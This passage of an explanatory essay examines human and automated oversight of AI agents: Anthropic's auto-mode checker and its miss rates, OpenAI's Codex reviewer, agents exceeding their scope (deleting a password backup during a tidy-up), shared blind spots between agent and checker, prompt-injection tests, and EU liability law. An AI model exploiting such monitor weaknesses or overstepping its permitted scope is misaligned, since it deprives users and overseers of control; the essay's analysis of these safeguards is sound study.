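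Anthropic puts more emphasis on the model's judgement while it works. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. It calls a model's ability to recognise and act on its own uncertainty an important safety property that complements permissions and human oversight. The comparison with the Model Spec is loose, because this is a research post rather than a set of rules. A scope works only if someone foresaw what to put in it. A model that asks when it is unsure can deal with surprises, but only if it notices them.

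Both companies argue against constant prompts, and both sell agents that are more attractive when they interrupt less. The argument may still be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to look at what users do once the prompts are gone.

### How people supervise a coding agent

In a study published on 18 February 2026, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with software that customers had connected to its models. Claude Code users approve each action by default, but they can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of their sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

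More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, stops to ask something or gets interrupted. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

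Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise. On this reading, new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude run, give routine commands little attention, and step in when something goes wrong, as the second view recommends. In 32% of interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or correct Claude, which partly supports this reading.

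The same figures can also mean that people supervise less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Someone who approves every action has a chance to refuse it, whereas someone on auto-approval has to notice the problem while Claude is working. Interruptions may rise because unattended agents make more mistakes, or because experienced users take on harder tasks, which Anthropic mentions as a possibility. Not every interruption is a sign of careful checking, since 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

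Claude's own pauses are similarly hard to interpret. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases, and to get approval before acting in only 11%. Most of the pauses helped to move the work along. Anthropic says that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may influence when it stops. Readers can't tell from the number of questions whether the agent asks the ones that Horvitz's rule would recommend.

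Comparing new and experienced users is also a problem. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The rise in auto-approval could therefore come partly from cautious people dropping out, not only from people changing their habits.

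The study shows that experienced users review fewer individual actions and interrupt somewhat more often. It does not report how many harmful actions users stopped under each arrangement, so it leaves open whether experienced users catch more mistakes and whether people who watch catch more than people who approve. As in Anthropic's June study of coding sessions, a model did the classifying, and privacy limits kept the company from inspecting the underlying conversations by hand.

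The data from customers' software give better support to the idea that people should save their attention for when it is needed. In a sample of nearly a million actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Checking only those would be manageable, provided that the software could identify them. But some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats both figures as upper limits because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

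### Being ready to step in

To step in, a person has to know what the agent is doing. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company who use agents daily. Their agents often worked for a few minutes at a time, and the users couldn't predict how long a task would take. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

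Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running record of its work too hard to follow, and watching felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and some got absorbed in it for longer than they meant to. A participant without a technical background couldn't judge the agent's work at all and said, "I basically trust it." Few of the participants were ready to step in throughout a run, even if the interface let them.

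Pu and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. It lists decisions the agent has made that the user may want to review and answers questions about the work, but it can't change anything. Sixteen people tried building a small web application and making a video, with and without Sidecar. With it, they felt less distracted, switched away less, and noticed choices that their own instructions had left open. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the panel's suggestions related to what the agent was doing.

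The experiment was small and didn't measure whether people prevented more mistakes, but it suggests that a person can follow an agent more closely if the software shows its decisions and not just its activity. The extra effort matters because the case for stepping in only when needed depends on saving people's attention. Following an agent closely enough to interrupt it well uses some of the attention saved.

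### When agents delegate to other agents

An agent may also hand parts of a job to other agents, which the user may never see. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose rules for such handovers, intended to inform the design of future protocols, the shared formats agents use to communicate. They argue that delegating work also means passing on authority and responsibility, and that someone has to answer for the result.

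Their main safety rule is that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the agent should divide the task into smaller parts until each one has a suitable test. For the London trip, software can check that a ticket has the right dates and costs less than a stated amount, but not that a hotel is pleasant. The agent could ask instead for a hotel within ten minutes' walk of the meetings, with a desk and a room away from the road, but the traveller might still dislike a hotel that meets all these conditions. Tomašev and colleagues accept that highly subjective tasks usually need a person to say what they value and to respond to drafts.

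The agent that delegates would then agree on a contract with the worker taking the task. The contract would set out what the result must achieve, how the parties will check it, and which penalties follow automatically if it falls short. It would also fix how often the worker reports, what private data it may see, and how far it may subdivide the job. The contract would protect the worker too, who would receive compensation for a cancelled task and could renegotiate if circumstances changed.

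Contracts of this kind address a weakness in long chains of agents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from studies of organisations, where it means the range of orders that people carry out without thinking about them. They argue that today's models comply with almost any request that doesn't break a clear rule. If one agent slightly misunderstands the user and passes the task on, the agents after it will probably carry out the misunderstanding.

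Suppose, for illustration, that a task passes through three handovers, each with an independent 95% chance of preserving what the user meant. Each agent would meet the 90% threshold from Horvitz's rule if it considered only its own handover. But the chance that the final action matches the user's wish is about 86%, so the last agent should not act unless it can check with someone. To know that, it would need to know how many handovers there had been. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is permissible but ambiguous in context, and then to challenge it or ask for human verification. They also warn that models tend to be overconfident and reluctant to question instructions, which makes this difficult.

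Long chains also make it harder to say who is responsible for a failure. The paper calls for strictly enforced audit records that show which agent did what, so that people can trace failures and successes. OpenAI's Model Spec addresses part of the same problem by requiring any agent that a model brings in to obey requests to stop and to work under the same scope, which limits what the whole chain may do.

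People still have to review whatever the agents pass back to them, and they get tired, as Mitchell and colleagues described. Tomašev and colleagues think it is crucial to find out how many agents one person can oversee without tiring or missing too much, and they expect the number to vary with the task.

Contracts also take effort. The paper allows agents to skip them for short, low-stakes and predictable tasks, where negotiating and checking could take more effort than the task is worth. Ordering a taxi would qualify. Unless a limit covers the total, a user whose agent runs a hundred such errands a month might spend more on them than on the trip to London, with no contract for any of them.

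## The view that automatic checks should replace most human approval

Some designers would hand most approvals to an automatic checker, so that even small tasks get reviewed without taking the user's time. People would still write the rules and answer the questions that the checker can't settle. The most active supporters are companies that sell coding agents, which have also produced most of the evidence.

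### The case for a machine reviewer

The argument starts from how rarely people reject approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% in August. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole jobs, perhaps because they can compare a plan with what they wanted, while a single command may mean little to them.

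Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. A reviewer's value depends on which actions it refuses. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company's checker refused far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did.

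An automatic checker also doesn't tire, and it can work at roughly the agent's speed. People who tire of approval prompts tend to grant broad permissions or turn the prompts off, which can leave nobody checking. Agents built by several AI companies went beyond their permitted scope in 2026, so some kind of check is needed.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code that has a second model decide whether to approve actions. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 describes a fixed order for handling each action. Claude Code first applies permission rules, which a user or an employer can write to always allow a command, always refuse it or always ask a person. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, since programmers normally keep earlier versions and can restore them. Nearly everything else goes to the second model, including most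 commands run on the computer and anything that reaches the internet.

The checker, by default the model Claude Sonnet 5, judges how much harm an action could do and whether the user asked for it. Suppose a user types "clean up old branches", meaning abandoned lines of work in a code project. Claude can list the branches without a check, because listing only reads data. When it then tries to delete a batch of them from the team's shared server, the checker blocks the deletion, because it would be hard to reverse and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Claude receives the reason for the block and can look for a safer way or ask the user. If the user then names the exact branches to delete, that instruction clears the block. Anthropic adapted this example from its own incident log.

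The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read, so the agent can't win approval with a persuasive excuse. On Anthropic's test set of overeager actions, the checker also did worse when it saw everything. But leaving material out gives the checker less information. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

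To save time and money, the checker works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, and only the actions it flags get a slower review, in which the model reasons before it decides. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But in a separate set of 52 real cases, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer interruptions. Horvitz's rule makes the same trade-off explicit, and here Anthropic decided how much weight to give each side.

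If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the next action. Neither limit is configurable. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached a limit, since there was no user to ask. By November, it let Claude keep working, although the blocked actions still didn't run.

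Codex works similarly. It runs inside a sandbox, a sealed area where it can act without review, and a separate agent reviews its requests to do anything outside. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, 10,000 actions produced 720 such requests. The reviewer refused seven. Codex found a safer way in four of those cases, and only three questions reached the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex stops after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Unlike Anthropic's checker, Codex's reviewer also reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands.

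### Actions that stay forbidden

Auto mode blocks some actions even when the user asks for them. The built-in rule of this kind covers sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and a user who wants to do so must leave auto mode or run the command personally. A specific instruction overrides most other blocks. Anthropic explains that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite a project's shared history, but an explicit request to overwrite it does.

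The ban on sending data out is a hard limit in the sense that the user's wishes don't affect it. But Anthropic wrote it in ordinary language for a model to interpret, so it works only when the checker recognises what an action does. A refusal rule in the permission settings is firmer, because Claude Code applies it in every mode, before the checker sees the action. Employees can't override a refusal rule set by their company's administrators, and Anthropic recommends such rules for anything that must never happen. A boundary the user only mentions in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've looked", is the least reliable. The checker respects it, but may lose it when Claude Code condenses a long conversation.

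Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits Claude's browser extension from making purchases or financial trades, creating accounts, or permanently deleting anything, whichever approval setting the user picks.

### From option to default

Auto mode went from a trial to the default setting in under five months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as an optional preview on the Team plan and recommended it for isolated environments, where a mistake can't spread far. All Claude Code users could choose it from 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that day on the news site 9to5Mac. Users who had already set a different default kept theirs.

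Enterprise customers at first had to opt in to auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan by 12 November. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use the configuration for American health-privacy law.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. By then, according to Anthropic's permissions guide, it was already the default in the browser extension's side panel on the Max and Team plans. The November documentation confirms the new default for Claude Code in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. The safety figures Anthropic published in August apply only to Claude Code. When someone uses another Claude app for email or a calendar, the checker has to recognise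 different kinds of harm, and keeping old versions, as programmers habitually do, doesn't undo a sent message.

### Harmful actions that get through

Both companies report that their checkers miss some harmful actions. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic's checker missed 17% of the harmful actions that Claude really attempted, a figure the company calls "the honest number". That is about nine misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

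In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent. It found something that looked like approval, such as an earlier yes to a similar action, but did not check what that approval covered. Users rarely spell out the limits of their approval. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder of five files. Two of the files are rubbish and one is a backup of passwords and keys. Three of the four coding agents deleted the backup. A checker also can't decide whether to allow an action by looking at the action alone. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that may issue a refund until someone withdraws its permission.

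The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

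Whether a miss rate like this is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake does and who would otherwise do the reviewing. Suppose, as in the invented example used to illustrate Horvitz's rule, that a right action is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −9, and asking a person subtracts 0.1. Suppose also that the agent is right 95% of the time, that the checker misses 17% of wrong actions and blocks 0.4% of right ones, and that running the checker subtracts nothing.

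| Reviewer | Average value if a mistake costs 9 | Average value if a mistake costs 99 |
|---|---|---|
| A person who catches every mistake | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The checker | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| A person who catches half the mistakes | 0.63 | −1.63 |

When mistakes do little harm, the checker slightly outperforms even a perfect reviewer, because it doesn't interrupt anyone. When mistakes do serious harm, a careful person is much better and a careless one is worse than doing nothing. Anthropic similarly says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. When it made auto mode the default in August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production (the live systems that customers use) themselves. This advice assumes that people will review carefully, and the case for auto mode includes reasons to doubt that.

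### Checkers that share the agent's mistakes

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If an agent proposes ten harmful actions and the checker misses 17% of harmful actions, whatever their cause, about two get through. But if the agent proposes five of the ten because it mistakes a live database for a test copy, and the checker makes the same mistake, all five get through, along with about one of the others.

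There is some evidence that models err together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The study compared many models' answers to test questions and didn't examine approvals of an agent's actions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) is closer to that case. It found that a model judges the same action differently when the context implies that the model produced it, and the effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer.

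Both companies reply that their checker is separate from the agent. OpenAI's researchers argue that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat approval as an obstacle, so they give the decision to another agent whose only job is to review. Anthropic goes further by hiding the agent's explanations from the checker. These measures probably reduce favouritism, but they don't give the checker different training, and by default one Claude model still checks another.

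The set of 52 real cases isn't enough to determine how serious this is, because it contains only actions that an employee refused or that came to light afterwards. A danger that the agent, the checker and the employee all overlooked would be missing from it.

### Who tests the checker

Anthropic built the checker, designed the tests and sells the product. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, which gives it a commercial reason to want good test results, though it has published some unflattering ones. *Overeager Coding Agents* also objects that companies' own tests cover a single agent on a closed set of cases.

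Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the checker with invented attacks. After Anthropic made improvements, Apollo tested it again with a set that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks that the checker missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. Part of the fall comes from attacks that Anthropic had already studied.

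Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page or file is meant to redirect an agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with its automatic reviewer. The attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, so the true success rate against the Claude models on new scenarios of the same kind could still be as high as about 4%. With the permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the checks could add little in this test.

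Anthropic arranged both outside tests, so neither is quite the independent confirmation that Willison asked for. OpenAI has published its reviewer's code and policy, which at least lets outsiders test them without an invitation.

### When people stop looking

Users who see few prompts might study each one more carefully, as they seem to do with plans, or might stop following the work. Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, so users have fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding. To follow Anthropic's advice about production, users have to recognise a high-stakes change before it happens or write a rule beforehand that forces a prompt.

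People could review the finished work instead. But ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that half of developers say they don't bother to check AI-generated code, because it takes longer than checking a colleague's. The article doesn't describe the survey behind this figure.

Claude Ship, which Anthropic released as a test version in November 2026, also automates part of that later review. By default, auto mode blocks Claude from approving its own code changes or merging a change that no person has approved. With Claude Ship, a team can write a policy that lets Claude approve routine changes and sends the rest to a person. Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security flaws, and advises most customers to start in a mode where it only observes.

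Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from its own Claude Code team, where automatic reviews are one part of a broader process. Between June and September, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, and the share it later reversed fell by more than 40%. Better reviews could explain that fall, but so could fewer people examining the code closely enough to find a reason to reverse it.

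## The view that makers and deployers should answer, and what the law requires

Anthropic decided how many harmful actions its checker would let through, and its customers bear the consequences. Some critics think that arguing about who should watch a machine distracts from the people with the most control over it. They think the company that makes a system and the organisation that puts it to use, its deployer, should answer for what it does and should not be able to pass that responsibility to whoever is at the screen.

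### Green's case against oversight rules

Governments use algorithms to advise judges, police officers and caseworkers, and lawmakers often allow this only if a person makes the final decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that set such conditions. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Fourteen require that staff be free to depart from the machine's advice. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none of them defines this precisely.

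Green argues that people can't do what any of these policies ask. An agency can get around a rule against solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". People who have discretion sometimes trust the system too much and sometimes override it badly. London police officers judged matches from a facial recognition system correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Efforts to make human involvement meaningful have also disappointed, because explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

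Green thinks these overseers face the "impossible task" that Bainbridge described in factories. But he also cites a study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the errors made by a child-welfare tool.

Green also objects that an oversight rule makes a flawed system look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use the score if it can't change a sentence, and that the court should have asked whether it was good enough if it can.

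The rule also gives officials somebody to blame. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the three companies behind the technology blamed the people who used it. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. These cases show officials and vendors using human oversight to defend their systems, but not that the agencies would have dropped the systems without the rule.

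### Testing the person and the machine together

Green would still keep people involved. He wants an agency to justify a system in writing before using it, and the public or an elected body to approve the justification. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar with surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the city council approves it.

The agency would first have to show that the algorithm should be used in the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make a rule-bound decision mostly by itself, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. People should decide alone when a case needs judgement and the algorithm is unreliable. In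 cases between these two, people should also decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The agency would also have to show that its staff can oversee the system. Researchers would run experiments with ordinary people, then with the professionals who will do the job, and the agency would keep monitoring after the launch. Suppose an agency tries a benefits tool on 1,000 old cases with known answers. The tool alone gets 900 right. Caseworkers override it 100 times, correcting 30 mistakes and spoiling 70 right answers, leaving 860 right. If a rule had merely required a caseworker, without testing, nobody would have known that the overrides led to 40 fewer correct decisions.

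This remedy suits a public agency that adopts one tool and keeps it for years. It suits agents less well, because companies replace the underlying models every few months and an old test may no longer apply. Someone who installs a heating agent at home can't run experiments, so only the maker or an outside tester could supply the evidence. Green's point still holds, because whoever claims that a person makes a system safe should be able to show it.

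### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person can protect an automated system in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over the system, and the technology keeps its reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft also switched to a mode in which the computer no longer prevented a stall, the loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the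 stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

Both junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft, so they had little of the practice that Bainbridge thought people need for emergencies. French investigators listed the design of the feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Elish attributes part of this focus to certification. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and no certificate covers how the two work together, so under those rules only the crew could have malfunctioned.

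A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023 over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash, but in May 2026 an appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports. The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Each company received the maximum fine of 225,000 euros. Both said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026), so the ruling isn't final.

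The verdict shows that a court can look past the nearest person, though here it took 17 years and a judgment of more than 400 pages. It doesn't refute Elish, who wrote about how people, mainly in America, perceive blame, and left legal liability aside. Elish also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. By the time newspapers covered the story, months of inquiry had already established that the manufacturer was at fault.

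Approval prompts could make it easier to blame the user of an agent. The log will record who pressed "allow" and when, but not whether that person could have understood the command.

### What professional overseers did with biased advice

Lawmakers often expect human overseers to stop machines from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with people who hire and lend for a living. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They did timed sums, as a stand-in for doing a job, and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay.

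The team then trained software to predict who would do well. A "fair" version could not use gender or nationality, while a "generic" version could use both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair version's grades and a third saw the generic version's. The team told the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

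The professionals followed both versions at the same low rate. Even when one applicant's overall grade was much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the software. The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women. The fair version removed that tendency, while the generic version led them to discriminate against women and also biased their choices against Italians.

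Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias. Unlike programmers who accept 97% of prompts, the overseers clearly weren't approving recommendations automatically, but they didn't filter out the discrimination either. The paper also concludes that people overrode the fair version to suit their own preferences. That claim is weaker, because the paper's analysis found that personal preferences had the same influence with the software as without it.

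The experiment was artificial, since participants earned about four to six euros, judged strangers on six characteristics and never learned whether they had chosen well. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet and society research, argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous applications. That may be true, since a loan officer can ask questions that this experiment left out. In interviews, thirteen participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. The Commission proposed the oversight rules in the EU's AI law, and its EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

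### The case for leaving losses with the user

There are good reasons to hold users responsible as well. The user picks the goal, decides which accounts the agent can reach, and benefits when the agent succeeds. Someone who hands over a bank password and turns off every warning has taken a risk that the maker may not know about. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, who is sometimes the user.

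Suppose a heating agent wastes an average of £5 of energy per household each year. Half the households set a spending limit and lose £1 each, and the other half set none and lose £9 each. If the maker has to repay everyone, it will probably add about £5 a year to the price. Careful households then pay £4 a year for other people's carelessness, and nobody has a financial reason to set a limit. A maker facing large claims might also withdraw the product, even from people who would have accepted the risk.

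But the same reasoning can also imply that the maker should bear the losses. Suppose better software would cost £1 per household and reduce the average loss from £5 to £3. No household can make that improvement by itself. If households bear the losses, the maker profits from the improvement only if buyers can tell that its agent wastes less, which is hard to judge in a shop.

Users' responsibility therefore depends a lot on whether they really chose the settings. Most people keep the default, so the maker largely decides how many households have a spending limit. It seems fair to hold users responsible for removing a limit they understood, but much less fair if they never saw one.

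### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act divides oversight between the maker and the deployer. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI for certain listed purposes, such as sorting job applicants or scoring people's credit, and AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for the products. The wording of Article 14 has not changed since the EU adopted it.

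As the European Commission's *Article 14* summarises the rule, makers must design high-risk systems to allow human oversight. In detail, the overseer must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

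The deployer must give the job to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

When a high-risk system acts by itself, the last two abilities matter most. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities where this would be disproportionate.

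The article requires that overseers be able to catch errors, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often they do. Green would ask for that evidence first. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that the act makes providers, its term for makers, responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, and that this doesn't adequately address causes in the system's design and the setting where people use it. In the EU experiment, even after a direct warning about discrimination, professionals followed the generic software no less than the fair version.

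Most agents that write code, shop or run a house fall outside Article 14, because those uses aren't on the high-risk list. But an agent can become high-risk when it is used for another purpose, and an employer who uses a general-purpose agent to reject job applicants may take on the maker's duties as well as the deployer's. The act relies on regulators and fines, and doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. The Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025.

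### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies most directly to decisions made with no human involved. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

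As Green points out, the word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires the reviewer's involvement to be more than "a token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had worked out the score, it withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

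The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because the lender can't explain a score it didn't calculate and the scoring company wouldn't have to. The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person merely approve a machine's decisions. If a recruiter approves nearly every rejection that an agent proposes, Article 22 probably still applies.

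The court didn't say how strong the reliance has to be. The professionals in the EU experiment often ignored the software, so a court might not find that they relied on it strongly, yet its advice still changed whom they chose. Article 22 protects the person a decision is about, so it gives little help to users whose own agents act badly for them, for example by selling their shares at a poor price.

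### Software as a defective product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after it is sold and, if its very purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. The rule on products meant to prevent damage might apply to an automatic checker, though no court has decided this.

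The maker's liability doesn't depend on whether the machine acted or advised. Users who approve an action may still weaken their claims, because a court can reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A stranger's fault doesn't reduce compensation, so if a hacker exploits a defect in an agent, the maker still owes the victim the full amount. Makers also can't exclude their liability in the terms that users accept.

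Proving a defect in a language model could be very hard, so the directive shifts some of the burden to the maker. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can try to rebut the presumption.

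The directive covers only some kinds of loss, and this limits it far more than the difficulty of proof.

| What a defective agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Overheats a boiler and starts a fire that damages the house | Yes, as damage to property |
| Heats an empty house all weekend | No, because the loss is only money |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, as destruction of private data |
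| Deletes a company's customer records | No, because only people can claim, and only for data not used for professional purposes |
| Sells savings at a bad price | No, because the loss is only money |

Agents mostly work with money and business data, so many of their most likely mistakes fall outside the directive. National contract law, negligence law or the terms of service may still provide a remedy, although brokers' terms often put such losses on the customer. The directive also mostly does not cover deployers. An employer that sets up an agent badly is responsible under other laws, unless it changed the product so substantially that it counts as a manufacturer.

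Lawmakers also made concessions to the software industry. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. A larger manufacturer can agree not to pass a claim on to a small software company. And a maker escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. Makers of language models may rely on this defense often, since even their own researchers can't predict every error. A claimant could reply that everyone knows these models make mistakes, even if nobody foresaw the particular one.

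### When an electronic agent makes a contract in America

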